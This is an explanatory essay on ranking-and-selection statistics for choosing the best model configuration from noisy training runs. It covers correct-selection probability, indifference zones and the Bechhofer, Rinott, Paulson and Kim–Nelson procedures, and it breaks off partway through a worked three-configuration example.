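# Choosing the best model configuration from noisy evaluations: ranking-and-selection guarantees and their limits

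## Why the best-looking configuration may not be the best

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing the best of several candidates from noisy measurements. The candidates may be fertilisers, drugs, factory layouts or, in machine learning, versions of a model. "Best" usually means the highest long-run average performance, which nobody can observe directly. An analyst can collect only a limited number of noisy results, and must decide how many to collect from each candidate and which candidate to pick at the end. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) describes the field in terms of these two decisions.

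Machine-learning developers face this problem whenever they train a model under several settings and keep the one with the highest score. Both training and the choice of test data involve chance, so a second attempt with the same settings would give a somewhat different score. The highest score in a results table therefore reflects both the quality of the configuration and luck, and a single table gives little indication of how much each contributed.

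### The set-up

Suppose there are k configurations. A configuration is one candidate in the comparison: a model, a prompt, a training recipe, or a hyperparameter setting (a value such as the learning rate, which the developer fixes before training starts). Configuration i has a true mean μᵢ, the average score it would get over endless repetitions of a stated kind. The difference between two true means is the gap between those configurations. A replication is one fresh noisy observation of a score, and replication j of configuration i has the form

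Yᵢⱼ = μᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where the noise εᵢⱼ averages out to zero in the long run. Nelson (2022), in *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, starts from essentially this description, with independent replications and a noise level that may differ from one configuration to the next. A selection rule is any recipe that turns the observations into a choice. The most obvious rule is to average each configuration's scores and take the highest average.

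A few terms help explain how that rule goes wrong. The sample mean is the average of the n scores observed for one configuration. The standard deviation, σ, measures how far a single score typically falls from the true mean. The standard error is the standard deviation of the sample mean. For n independent replications it equals σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many replications. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator and so fixes its random choices, such as a network's initial weights. A run is one complete training or evaluation of a configuration with its own seed.

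The words "of a stated kind" in the definition of the true mean matter because the better configuration on one division of the data may not be the better one across many divisions. In *FIESTA*, Moss, Moore and colleagues (2019) compared two programs that find names of people and places in text. The programs were identical except that one represented the characters of each word with a convolutional neural network and the other with an LSTM, a recurrent design common at the time. They divided the data into training, validation and test parts in 150 different ways and ran each program on every division with five seeds. The LSTM version was better overall, but of three individual divisions that they picked out, one pointed to the other program, even with five seeds behind each result.

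More seeds on that one division of the data would not have corrected the mistake, because they would only have shown more precisely which program does better on that division. Moss and colleagues therefore defined a model's true mean as its expected score over both fresh seeds and fresh divisions. Redrawing only the seed estimates a different quantity, and the model that is best by that measure may not be the best by theirs.

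### Two configurations, three runs each

Suppose configurations A and B have true means of 80.5 and 80.0 on some test, with a standard deviation from seed to seed of 1 point for both, and each is run three times. A might score 79.6, 81.0 and 80.3, which average 80.3, while B scores 80.9, 79.8 and 81.2, which average 80.6. B then leads by 0.3 points, even though A's true mean is 0.5 points higher. This is ordinary seed-to-seed variation, since no score lies more than 1.2 points from its true mean.

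How often does this occur? Each sample mean has a standard error of 1/√3, or about 0.58 points. The comparison depends on the difference between the two sample means, and that difference is noisier than either mean alone. When the two sets of runs are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add, as Goldsman (2020), in *Comparing Systems*, sets out in his lecture slides on comparing simulated systems:

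standard deviation of the difference = √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82.

The observed difference therefore has a mean of 0.5, the true gap, and a standard deviation of 0.82. B, the worse configuration, comes out ahead whenever the difference falls below zero, which is 0.5/0.82 ≈ 0.61 standard deviations below the mean. If the noise is normally distributed, this happens in about 27% of comparisons.

The worse configuration would win 36% of the time with one run each, 13% with ten, and about 3% with thirty. The size of the gap matters just as much. With three runs each, the worse configuration would win less than 1% of the time if the gap were 2 points, and about 45% of the time if it were 0.1. Choosing wrongly in that last case does little harm, because the chosen configuration is only a tenth of a point worse.

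The more configurations are compared, the less likely the best one is to get the highest average, because each additional configuration could get a lucky result. If one of ten configurations has a true mean of 80.5 and the other nine have true means of 80.0, then under the same assumptions, and again with three runs each, the best configuration gets the highest average only about 30% of the time. That is still more often than any other single configuration.

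An analyst who must pick A or B, with equal numbers of runs and nothing else to go on, should still pick the one with the higher average. That choice is right 73% of the time, and the average loss is 0.27 × 0.5, or about 0.14 points of performance. These six runs can be enough to make the choice, but a published claim that the winner is the better model needs much more evidence.

### From testing equality to finding the best

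Ranking and selection grew out of dissatisfaction with a standard test. In mid-twentieth-century agricultural and clinical trials, experimenters with several grains or drug treatments commonly tested whether all of them had the same mean. They usually used the analysis of variance, which compares the spread between the groups' averages with the spread inside the groups. When the test rejects equality, the experimenter learns that at least one treatment differs from the rest, which Goldsman remarks is no surprise, but not which one to use. When it fails to reject equality, a farmer still has to choose a grain to sow. Milton and Rizvi (1989), in *On Computation of Integrals for Selection from Multivariate Normal Populations*, say the test is often inadequate for an experimenter whose real goal is to find the best drug or fertiliser.

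In *A Multiple Decision Procedure for Certain Problems in the Analysis of Variance* (1949), Edward Paulson considered what should follow a rejection. Histories of the subject usually start with this paper, though it doesn't get most of the credit. According to Fu and Henderson (2017), in *History of Seeking Better Solutions, aka Simulation Optimization*, Paulson proposed several kinds of statistical guarantee that an experimenter might want, but no practical sampling rules for achieving them. Bahadur and Robbins also studied the problem in *The Problem of the Greater Mean* (1950), for the case of two normal populations. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020), a later treatment of ranking as a decision problem, traces Bahadur's work on several populations to a suggestion from the statistician Harold Hotelling.

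The first provable guarantees came a few years later. In *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure* (1954), Bechhofer recast the equality test as a decision about rank. He showed how to calculate, before the experiment begins, how many observations are needed to rank correctly with a desired probability, given the differences that matter to the experimenter. Shanti Gupta, then a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina, read the paper soon after it appeared. In *A Conversation with Shanti Gupta* (McDonald, 1998), he recalled that he and his supervisor, R. C. Bose, thought some experimenters would want a group of worthwhile candidates to carry forward rather than a single winner. Gupta's 1956 thesis gave a rule for choosing such a group.

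Computer simulation was a natural next application for these methods, because an engineer who simulates several designs for a factory or a queue has the same problem as the agronomist. Fu and Henderson found researchers pointing this out as early as 1963. Some in that period also argued that testing whether designs are equal made no sense in simulation, because the engineer already knows that they differ. The argument also applies to machine learning, where two training recipes that differ in any substantial way will hardly ever have exactly equal true means.

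Engineers were nevertheless slow to adopt the methods. For a long time the procedures could handle only about ten candidates with a reasonable amount of sampling, too few for most simulation studies. From about 2001, better ways of discarding clearly inferior candidates early eased that limit. The way data were collected had also changed. Field trials take a long time, so the early procedures collected observations in one or two large batches. Simulations produce results one after another, and from the 1990s statisticians designed procedures that analyze the existing data before collecting more. Training runs often cost far more than simulations of queues, but their results can also arrive one at a time, and the developer can act on each one before starting the next run.

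Large numbers of candidates remain a difficulty. Hong and colleagues note that the classical procedures usually handled fewer than 500 candidates, whereas a scheduling problem with three components and 50 options for each has 125,000. The number of configurations in a hyperparameter grid multiplies in the same way.

Computer scientists approached the problem through the "multi-armed bandit", an imaginary slot machine with several arms that pay out at different unknown rates. Most bandit research asks how a player can earn as much as possible while still learning which arm pays best. In the variant called best-arm identification, the player only has to name the best arm at the end, regardless of earnings along the way. Ranking and selection has the same goal, and *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification* (2022) treats the two phrases as names for one problem. But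 in 2017 Fu and Henderson saw little exchange between the two communities, and thought this a pity because both go back to Bechhofer.

Ranking-and-selection procedures typically assume normal noise with an unknown standard deviation, which they estimate from the data. Bandit theorists more often assume that scores lie within fixed limits, or that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations are at least as rare as under a normal distribution of some stated width. Accuracy always lies between 0 and 100%, so it meets the first of these bandit assumptions. But a procedure that relies only on that range has to allow for noise far larger than the one-point standard deviation in the example above, so it needs many more runs. Assuming normal noise allows smaller samples, but the promised error rate may be wrong if the noise is not normal.

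### What to report and when to stop

Bechhofer and Gupta in effect disagreed about what an analyst should report. A single pick suits someone who has to deploy one model. A subset that contains the best configuration with high probability suits someone who can test the remaining candidates further. Another advantage of the subset is that it grows when the data are poor. In one of Nelson's simulated examples with 100 candidates, the subset held 16 after ten replications of each and seven after a hundred. A full ranking is the hardest result to get right, because every neighbouring pair has to be in the right order, including pairs near the bottom that matter little. Leaderboards routinely print full rankings, although many readers only want to know which model to use.

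The analyst also needs a rule for when to stop sampling. Under fixed precision, the analyst chooses a permitted error probability α and a smallest difference that matters, δ. Sampling continues until the procedure can guarantee picking the best configuration with probability at least 1 − α, provided that its lead is at least δ. With noisy configurations, this may require more runs than are feasible. Under a fixed budget, the analyst has a set number of runs and tries to allocate them so that the final choice is as good as possible, but the reliability of that choice is uncertain. Nelson attaches no confidence statement to the winner of his fixed-budget example, even though he regards the method as highly effective.

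Bandit researchers call fixed precision "fixed confidence". Moss and colleagues expected it to appeal mainly to researchers who want to claim that a model is state of the art. They expected fixed budgets to be common in industry, where a team has a quota of computing time and must choose a configuration by the time it runs out. They added that a method designed for one setting will probably do well in the other, though the best performance requires subtly different algorithms.

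Kaufmann (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, showed that with two arms the fixed-budget setting may need less data than the fixed-confidence setting for the same reliability, contrary to what experience with classical hypothesis tests would suggest. The title of *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) states the relation in general terms, and the full version adds the qualification "up to logarithmic factors".

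*Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) treats the problem as belonging to neither of these two settings. A developer who can put a price on both a training run and a point of lost accuracy does not need to fix α or the budget in advance, and can stop when the next run would cost more than it is likely to save.

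## Probability of correct selection and the indifference zone

Fixed-precision procedures come with a guarantee about the probability of correct selection, or PCS: the chance that the procedure picks the configuration with the highest true mean. That chance depends on what the true means are. Write μ for the arrangement of means, the list μ₁, …, μₖ of all the true means in a problem. Then

PCS(μ) = P(the procedure picks the best configuration, when the true means are μ),

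and a guarantee has the form PCS(μ) ≥ 1 − α for every μ in some stated class. The target 1 − α has to be higher than 1/k, because drawing a configuration out of a hat already achieves 1/k. If several configurations tie for the highest true mean, picking any of them counts as correct. Hong and colleagues follow this convention, as do Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*.

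### What the probability refers to

In this definition, the true means are fixed and only the noise varies. If a developer repeated the whole selection exercise thousands of times on the same configurations, with fresh seeds each time, the PCS would be the share of those exercises that ended with the best configuration. It describes the procedure and can be calculated before any data are collected, so it is not the degree of belief that anyone should have in one particular pick.

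Suppose the developer compares A and B with 22 runs each, which is enough for a PCS of 95% when σ is 2 points and the true gap is 1 point. The PCS is the same whether A finishes 3 points ahead or 0.1 points ahead, although the larger lead is much stronger evidence that A is better. To calculate the probability that a particular pick is correct, the developer needs a prior distribution, which describes what she believed about the true means before the runs. If she considered every size of gap equally plausible, she should be practically certain of A after a 3-point lead but only 57% sure after a 0.1-point lead.

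Eckman and Henderson explain that the problem is fixed and the pick is random for the PCS, while the reverse is true for the Bayesian probability.

A correct report of a result must also state the condition on which the guarantee depends. Nelson gives an example with 11 simulated systems whose means are 0.1 apart. After the procedure picks system 11, he claims 95% confidence in that choice only if the system leads the runner-up by at least 0.1. Without that condition the claim would be false, for a reason that is not specific to his procedure.

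### Why no fixed number of runs is enough

No number of runs chosen in advance can make the guarantee hold for every set of true means with a single best configuration. For two configurations A and B, let the power function β(d) be the probability that the procedure picks A when A's true mean exceeds B's by d, with d negative when B is better. With α = 0.05, the guarantee would require β(d) to be at least 0.95 for every positive d, however small, and at most 0.05 for every negative d. But with normal noise and a fixed number of runs, β is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0.05 to 0.95 at d = 0.

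Hong and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating selection as a set of hypothesis tests. When two configurations are tied, the probabilities of the two kinds of error add up to one, so they cannot both be small.

If the analyst picks the higher average, β(0) is one half, and the PCS is barely higher than that for gaps close to zero. Even with 10,000 runs of each configuration and σ = 2, a true gap of 0.01 points gives a PCS of only 64%. Extra runs narrow the range of gaps for which the PCS is below 95%, but never eliminate it.

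Bechhofer's solution in 1954 was to ask for less. The analyst names δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, and the guarantee becomes

PCS(μ) ≥ 1 − α whenever the best true mean exceeds the second best by at least δ.

The arrangements that meet this condition form the preference zone, and all the others form the indifference zone, so named because an analyst who has chosen δ honestly does not mind which of two configurations that differ by less than δ is selected. The power function can now rise from 0.05 at d = −δ to 0.95 at d = δ, and the guarantee does not apply between those values.

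The indifference zone is a set of arrangements of the configurations' true scores, so a single configuration less than δ behind the best puts the whole problem inside it. If one of ten configurations is 0.3 points behind the best and the other eight are 10 points behind, an analyst who chose δ = 1 has no PCS guarantee.

### Bechhofer's procedure

Bechhofer's rule is to run every configuration n times and pick the one with the highest average. *Selecting the Best System* (Kim and Nelson, 2003) shows how to derive n when the noise is independent and normal, with the same known σ for every configuration. In practice σ is nearly always unknown, and the analyst then needs a procedure such as Rinott's or Kim and Nelson's.

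Number the configurations so that configuration 1 is the best, and write Ȳᵢ for the sample mean of configuration i. The pick is correct when Ȳ₁ is higher than Ȳᵢ for every rival i. The difference Ȳᵢ − Ȳ₁ is normal, with mean −(μ₁ − μᵢ) and standard deviation σ√(2/n). Subtracting that mean and dividing by that standard deviation gives a standard normal variable Zᵢ, and the pick is correct when

Zᵢ < (μ₁ − μᵢ) / (σ√(2/n)) for every rival i.

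The right-hand side contains the true gaps, which nobody knows. In the preference zone, however, every gap is at least δ, so the right-hand side is at least δ/(σ√(2/n)). Now let h be the number for which all k − 1 of the Zᵢ fall below h with probability exactly 1 − α. The PCS is then at least 1 − α as long as δ/(σ√(2/n)) is at least h. Solving for n gives

n = ⌈2h²σ²/δ²⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

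The constant h is thus the 1 − α quantile of the largest of k − 1 standard normal variables. With two configurations there is only one such variable, so h is 1.645 for α = 0.05. With more rivals h has to be higher, since any one of them could get a lucky average. Each pair of variables has a correlation of 1/2 because they all involve Ȳ₁, so an unlucky set of runs for the best configuration makes every rival look better at once.

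Analysts used to look h up in printed tables. Nelson recommends estimating such constants by simulation, which is easy here. The analyst draws k standard normal numbers, subtracts the first from each of the others, divides the differences by √2 and keeps the largest result. After many repetitions, h is the value that 95% of the results fall below. Anyone who uses a table should check how its author defines the constant. Goldsman absorbs the √2 into h and writes n = ⌈(hσ/δ)²⌉, so combining his constant with Kim and Nelson's formula would double the number of runs.

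The derivation replaced every true gap with δ, which is exact when each rival is δ below the best. This arrangement is called the least favourable because no other arrangement in the preference zone has a lower PCS. Widening any gap makes it easier for the best configuration to beat that rival and doesn't affect its comparisons with the others. The smallest n that achieves 95% in the least favourable arrangement therefore achieves at least 95% throughout the zone, and any smaller n would fall short in that arrangement. In *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, Fabian (1962) questioned whether the least favourable arrangement always matches the practical problem behind a ranking task, and concluded that it does when the task is to choose the largest mean.

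### What the guarantee costs

With σ = 2 points, δ = 1 point and α = 0.05, the formula gives 2 × 1.645² × 4 ≈ 21.6 for two configurations, so the developer needs 22 runs of each. For ten configurations, h is about 2.42, so it takes 47 runs of each, or 470 in total. The table shows the number of runs for other values of k and δ, with the same σ and α.

| Configurations (k) | h | Runs each, δ = 2 | Runs each, δ = 1 | Runs each, δ = 0.5 | Total runs, δ = 1 |
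|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.64 | 6 | 22 | 87 | 44 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 10 | 38 | 150 | 190 |
| 10 | 2.42 | 12 | 47 | 187 | 470 |
| 100 | 3.05 | 19 | 75 | about 300 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 3.53 | 25 | about 100 | about 400 | about 100,000 |

The number of runs per configuration grows slowly with k. Raising k from ten to a thousand only about doubles it, but the total number of runs still rises roughly two-hundredfold because there are a hundred times as many configurations.

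The choice of δ matters far more. Halving it quadruples the number of runs, and at δ = 0.1 even a comparison of two configurations needs 2,165 runs of each. Raising the target probability has a smaller effect. With two configurations and δ = 1, going from 95% to 99% increases the runs of each from 22 to 44. In Goldsman's examples with four systems, detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations with 95% probability takes 24 observations of each system, while detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 99% probability takes 361. Detecting the smaller difference with 95% probability would take 213.

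These figures are often pessimistic because they allow for an arrangement of configurations that may be very different from the real one. Suppose ten configurations are evenly spaced, each 1 point worse than the one before. With 47 runs each, the PCS is about 99%, but 22 runs each would be enough for 95%, since only the runner-up is likely to be selected by mistake. Kim and Nelson describe Bechhofer's procedure as essentially a power calculation, which researchers use to choose a sample size before an experiment. Like any such calculation, it doesn't adjust the sample size as results come in.

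### Two identical configurations

Now suppose that A and B have the same true mean, perhaps because the change that distinguishes them has no effect. The developer follows Bechhofer's procedure with σ = 2, δ = 1 and 22 runs each. Every time she repeats the procedure, one average will be higher and she will select a winner, A in half the cases and B in the other half.

The winner's lead can look convincing even when the configurations are identical. With two identical configurations and 22 runs of each, the lead averages about 0.5 points and exceeds one point in about one exercise in ten. The procedure gives the developer no way to conclude that there is no difference. With ten identical configurations, she would use 470 runs to make what is effectively a random choice.

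If the two configurations are exactly tied, the usual convention counts either pick as correct, so the PCS is 100%. If A is better by a tiny amount, only A is correct and the PCS drops to just over 50%. It rises to only 57% at a true gap of 0.1 points and 80% at 0.5. The PCS is therefore a poor measure of harm near a tie, where the wrong pick is almost as good as the right one. Eckman and Henderson prefer a guarantee that the pick will be within δ of the best, which also applies in the indifference zone.

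If two configurations are tied, choosing either does little harm to a developer who only has to deploy a model, but a claim that the chosen one is better would be false. The PCS guarantee supports such a claim only if there is some other reason to believe the true gap is at least δ.

### Dropping δ

With a very small δ, the true arrangement almost certainly lies outside the indifference zone, but Bechhofer's formula then requires an impractically large sample, because the sample size depends on δ and not on the true gaps. Sampling one run at a time can help. In Nelson's example with 11 systems, σ was 2 and δ was 0.1, so Bechhofer's formula would require about 4,800 observations of each system. Nelson instead used Paulson's 1964 procedure, which discards systems as soon as they are clearly inferior. It discarded the first system after 422 observations and the last rival after 2,035.

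Paulson's procedure still needs a value for δ. *Indifference-Zone-Free Selection of the Best* (Fan, Hong and Nelson, 2016) showed how to do without one. The continuity argument rules out the ideal guarantee when the number of runs is fixed in advance, but not when sampling can continue as long as necessary.

Their idea relies on the running total of the differences between A's and B's scores when a developer runs the two side by side. If the true means are equal, the total fluctuates around zero, and its typical distance from zero after n pairs of runs is proportional to √n. Even its largest fluctuations grow only slightly faster than √n, by a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. If the true means differ by d, the total also drifts away from zero by d per pair on average, and this drift eventually outgrows the fluctuations, however small d is. The developer can therefore draw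 a boundary on each side of zero that widens faster than the fluctuations but more slowly than any steady drift, and wait for the total to cross one of them.

To put configurations with different noise levels on the same scale, Fan and colleagues divide by s², the variance of a single difference. After n pairs they set t = n/s² and track Z = t(Ȳ_A − Ȳ_B), which is the running total divided by s². One boundary that works is

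g(t) = √((t + 1)(c + ln(t + 1))).

The analyst eliminates B if Z rises to g(t) and A if Z falls to −g(t). With more than two configurations, the analyst makes this comparison for every surviving pair after each round of runs, until one configuration is left. The constant c depends on k, α and the size of the first batch of runs, which the analyst uses to estimate s². For two configurations at α = 0.05, c falls from about 7.4 with ten runs of each in the first batch to about 4.4 with forty. A simple approximation for small α and a large first batch is c = −2 ln(2α/(k − 1)), which gives about 4.6 in this example.

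The proof that this achieves the target PCS relies on the fact that a wrong pick can happen only if some rival eliminates the best configuration. The error probability is therefore at most the sum of the k − 1 rivals' probabilities of doing so. Each of these is highest when the rival's true mean is almost equal to the best, because any true gap makes the total drift away from the wrong boundary. Fan and colleagues therefore choose c so that a total with no drift would cross a given boundary with probability α/(k − 1). The error probabilities for all the rivals then add up to at most α, whatever the true gaps are. For normal noise the guarantee holds at any α, even with estimated variances, as long as c accounts for the size of the first batch. For the simple approximation, and for other kinds of noise, they prove it only in the limit as α approaches zero and the first batch grows.

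The number of runs now adapts to the true gap. The next table compares this method with Bechhofer's for two configurations, with σ = 2 and α = 0.05. For Bechhofer's procedure, the developer has chosen δ = 0.5. The figures for the widening boundary are rough estimates of when the total crosses it. They use c = 4.6 and assume the total follows its average path exactly.

| True gap | Bechhofer: runs each | Bechhofer: PCS | Widening boundary: runs each |
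|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87 | over 99.9% | 17 |
| 1 | 87 | over 99.9% | 61 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 95% | 270 |
| 0.1 | 87 | 63% | 9,300 |

The widening boundary requires fewer runs when the true gap is large compared with the δ that the developer would have chosen. When the gap is small, it requires many more, because sampling continues until the two configurations can be distinguished. Fan and colleagues prove that, for small α, the expected number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the true gap. Near-ties therefore require as many runs as they do under Bechhofer's formula with a tiny δ, but the developer needs that many only if a near-tie exists.

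Their simulations also illustrate the risk of guessing δ badly. They compared their method with an updated version of the Kim–Nelson procedure, which eliminates configurations in a similar way but relies on δ. In one test with 20 configurations and a target of 95%, their method needed 2,816 observations on average and picked the best configuration 99% of the time. The Kim–Nelson version needed only 1,371 when δ equaled the best configuration's true lead, but about 14,700 when δ was an eighth of the lead. When δ was four times the lead, it needed very few observations but picked the best configuration only 70% of the time. Its guarantee did not apply in that case because the lead was smaller than δ.

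In another test, Fan and colleagues chose bases for four ambulances from 495 possible plans, aiming to reach as many calls as possible within eight minutes. The best plan reached 81.89% of calls in time and the runner-up 81.62%. They argued that no difference is too small to matter when lives are at stake, so any choice of δ would be hard to defend. Their method found the best plan in all 1,000 repetitions, using about 21,000 observations on average. The Kim–Nelson version with δ at one percentage point used about 7,900 observations and found the best plan 93% of the time. With δ at 0.1 percentage points, it always found the best plan but used about 111,000 observations.

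### What happens at an exact tie

If two configurations are identical, the total has no drift and may never reach either boundary. How often this happens depends on c. At α = 0.05, a driftless total crosses each boundary with probability of about 5%, so the developer would stop and pick one of the two in about 10% of cases and sample forever in the other 90%. Ties between inferior configurations cause less trouble, because the best configuration normally eliminates both. If the best is unique, the probability of never stopping is at most α.

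The stronger guarantee can require endless sampling, which no real project can do, so Fan and colleagues suggest an optional limit. The analyst chooses an error tolerance, again written δ, and stops when tδ = g(t), the point at which a total with a true gap of δ would be expected to cross the boundary. If several configurations remain, the analyst picks the one with the highest average. For small α, the pick is within δ of the best with probability at least about 1 − α. In the two-configuration example, a tolerance of 1 point limits sampling to about 61 runs each, compared with 22 under Bechhofer's procedure. A tolerance of 0.1 points raises the limit to about 9,300.

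A small tolerance adds fewer evaluations here than a small δ does in Bechhofer's formula, because it matters only when the configurations are too close to separate earlier. If the procedure stops at the limit, the developer learns that both configurations survived, whereas Bechhofer's procedure would have given her only the one it selected. If she runs out of money before the limit, she can stop and report the survivors, which include the best configuration with probability at least 1 − α.

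Later work makes δ optional. *Bonferroni-Free and Indifference-Zone-Flexible Sequential Elimination Procedures for Ranking and Selection* (2023) also avoids adding up a separate error probability for each rival, a step that makes the method of Fan and colleagues more conservative than necessary. A Purdue University thesis, *Sequential Procedures for the ”Selection” Problems in Discrete Simulation Optimization*, explains that "flexible" means the analyst may leave δ out but can benefit from supplying it.

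## Selection when the noise level is unknown: the Rinott and Kim–Nelson procedures

Bechhofer's formula needs σ, but a developer with a new training recipe rarely knows how much its score varies from seed to seed. The noise may also differ between configurations. In Kim and Nelson's simulation of five inventory policies, the largest variance was almost four times the smallest.

When σ is unknown, no number of runs fixed in advance can provide the indifference-zone guarantee, because a large enough σ would make the PCS barely better than that of a random choice. The developer therefore has to sample in at least two stages, using the first to estimate the noise and later ones to collect as many runs as that estimate requires.

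### Why a plugged-in estimate is not enough

Estimating the variance from a few runs and putting the estimate into Bechhofer's formula can leave the PCS below its target. In the earlier example with two configurations, σ = 2 points, δ = 1 point and α = 0.05, the correct number is 22 runs each. Suppose the developer runs A and B three times each and estimates the noise from the three differences between their scores. In 22% of cases, her estimate of the standard deviation will be less than half the true value, and the formula will give six runs or fewer. In other cases the estimate will be too high, but the extra runs don't make up for the underestimates, because the PCS can't rise much above 95%. If A's true lead is 1 point, the overall PCS is about 89%, so she picks the wrong configuration about twice as often as she intended.

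In 1945, the statistician Charles Stein showed how to choose the number of runs when the variance is unknown. In a normal sample, the mean and the sample variance are independent, so using the first-stage variance to set the number of further runs does not bias the final average. The lead divided by its estimated standard error then follows Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. With two configurations, the developer only has to replace the normal constant 1.645 with the corresponding t value, which is 2.920 after three first-stage runs and 1.833 after ten. Because the number of runs depends on the square of this constant, starting from three runs roughly triples the number required compared with a known variance.

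### Rinott's two-stage procedure

Yosef Rinott extended this idea to any number of configurations in 1978. His procedure allows each configuration to have its own unknown variance, and works as follows:

1. Choose α, δ and a first-stage size n₀, and find the constant h_R for that n₀, α and number of configurations.
2. Run every configuration n₀ times and calculate its sample variance Sᵢ².
3. Set the total number of runs for configuration i to Nᵢ = max{n₀, ⌈h_R²Sᵢ²/δ²⌉}.
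4. Run configuration i another Nᵢ − n₀ times.
5. Average all Nᵢ scores of each configuration and pick the highest average.

Noisier configurations get more runs. When Nelson applied the procedure to four simulated designs for a failure-prone system, with 50 first-stage replications each, the least variable design needed 625 replications in total and the most variable 1,244.

The formula for Nᵢ ensures that the estimated variance of each average, Sᵢ²/Nᵢ, is at most δ²/h_R². If the estimates were exact, h_R would simply be √2 times Bechhofer's h. Since they are not, h_R has to be larger, and Rinott's calculation averages over the possible errors. Let ν = n₀ − 1, let Φ be the standard normal distribution function and let f be the density of the chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which describes how νSᵢ²/σᵢ² varies. The constant solves

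∫₀^∞ [ ∫₀^∞ Φ( h_R / √(ν(1/x + 1/y)) ) f(x) dx ]^(k−1) f(y) dy = 1 − α.

Here y represents the error in the best configuration's variance estimate and x the error in a rival's. The inner integral is the probability of beating one rival that is δ behind, and the power k − 1 extends this to all rivals. *Statistical Selection of the Best System* (Goldsman, Kim and Nelson, 2005) gives a version of the equation that reserves half of α for an initial screening step. For four systems, a target of 90% and n₀ = 20, Goldsman gives h_R = 2.720.

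A small first stage increases the total number of runs because the constant has to cover the risk of a badly underestimated variance. In the example with two configurations, h_R is about 4.5 for n₀ = 3, and the procedure needs over 80 runs of each on average. With n₀ = 10, h_R falls to about 2.6 and the average to about 28 runs, not far from the 22 that would be enough if σ were known. A very large first stage also wastes runs. *Selection Procedures with Standardized Time Series Variance Estimators* (Goldsman and Marshall, 1999) plots the expected sample size for a case with the same ratio of σ to δ. Beyond about 30 first-stage observations, the second stage was usually unnecessary, and each additional first-stage observation only increased the total sample size.

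The best first-stage size, n₀, also depends on the number of configurations, k. As k grows, the constant comes from further out in the tail, where the t distribution differs most from the normal. Jacobovic and Zuk (2017), in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations*, suggest that n₀ should grow with the logarithm of k. They also compare Rinott's procedure with an earlier one by Dudewicz and Dalal, which weights observations unequally in the final average. With a fixed n₀ and very many configurations, Rinott's procedure needs more observations by a constant factor, but they conjecture that this disadvantage disappears if n₀ grows logarithmically with k.

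### Paulson's procedure: eliminating configurations early

Rinott's procedure uses the first stage only to estimate variances, so a configuration that is 10 points behind after that stage still gets all its remaining runs. One improvement is to discard clearly inferior configurations after the first stage and apply Rinott's procedure to the rest, dividing α between the two steps. Paulson's 1964 procedure checks for inferior configurations after every round of runs.

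Paulson assumed a known σ that is the same for every configuration. After r runs of each, his procedure compares the configurations' total scores and discards any whose total is behind the leader's by more than a − λr, or by any amount once that expression is negative. The analyst chooses λ between 0 and δ, and sets

a = σ² ln((k − 1)/α) / (δ − λ).

This works because, if each step of a random total is normal with a negative mean, the chance that the total ever rises above a level a shrinks exponentially as a increases. A rival that is at least δ worse than the best can eliminate it only if the rival's lead in total score, plus λr, rises above a. That sum falls by at least δ − λ per run on average, so the chance that it ever rises above a is at most exp(−(δ − λ)a/σ²), which equals α/(k − 1) for Paulson's choice of a. Adding these bounds over the k − 1 rivals shows that the chance of eliminating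 the best is at most α, however many checks are made.

With two configurations, σ = 2, δ = 1, α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the permitted deficit starts at about 24 points and shrinks by half a point per run, reaching zero after 48 runs. If the true gap is 1 point, the total typically crosses the boundary after about 16 runs of each configuration, compared with Bechhofer's fixed 22. If the true gap is 3 points, it takes about seven. But an unlucky comparison can last for 48 runs.

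### The Kim–Nelson procedure

In 2001 Kim and Nelson adapted Paulson's method to unknown and unequal variances. Their procedure, usually called KN, has four steps:

1. Choose α, δ and n₀, and calculate η = ½[(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀−1)) − 1] and h² = 2η(n₀ − 1).
2. Run every configuration n₀ times. For each pair i and j, calculate S²ᵢⱼ, the sample variance of the n₀ differences Yᵢₗ − Yⱼₗ, where l numbers the runs. Set r = n₀.
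3. Eliminate configuration i if its average is lower than that of any surviving configuration j by more than the margin Wᵢⱼ(r) = max{0, (δ/2r)(h²S²ᵢⱼ/δ² − r)}.
4. If one configuration remains, pick it. Otherwise run each survivor once more, increase r by one and return to step 3.

The procedure estimates the variances from the first stage alone and does not update them later. Because it uses differences between scores, the developer may run all the configurations on the same seeds or data splits, which usually reduces S²ᵢⱼ. Rinott's original procedure requires the configurations' scores to be independent.

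For one pair of configurations, the rule can be shown on a graph of the running total of their score differences against the number of runs. Multiplying the margin by r gives two straight boundary lines, which start at ±h²S²ᵢⱼ/(2δ) and meet at zero after h²S²ᵢⱼ/δ² runs, forming a triangle. Both configurations survive as long as the total stays inside the triangle. Hong and Nelson (2005) explain that the choice between the two depends on whether the total leaves through the top or the bottom. Unlike the widening boundaries of Fan and colleagues, KN's converge, so the procedure must reach a decision.

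### A worked example with three configurations

Suppose a developer compares A, B and C with α = 0.05, δ = 1 point and n₀ = 5, using the same seeds for all three. Then 2α/(k − 1) = 0.05, which gives η ≈ 1.736 and h² ≈ 13.9. The scores in the table are invented.

| Seed | A | B | C | A's average lead over B | Margin for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 77.6 | | |
| 2 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 81.1 | | |
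| 3 | 80.2 | 79.6 | 77.9 | | |
| 4 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 80.3 | | |
| 5 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 81.3 | 81.0 | – | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 80.7 | 80.9 | – | 0.44 | 0.49 |
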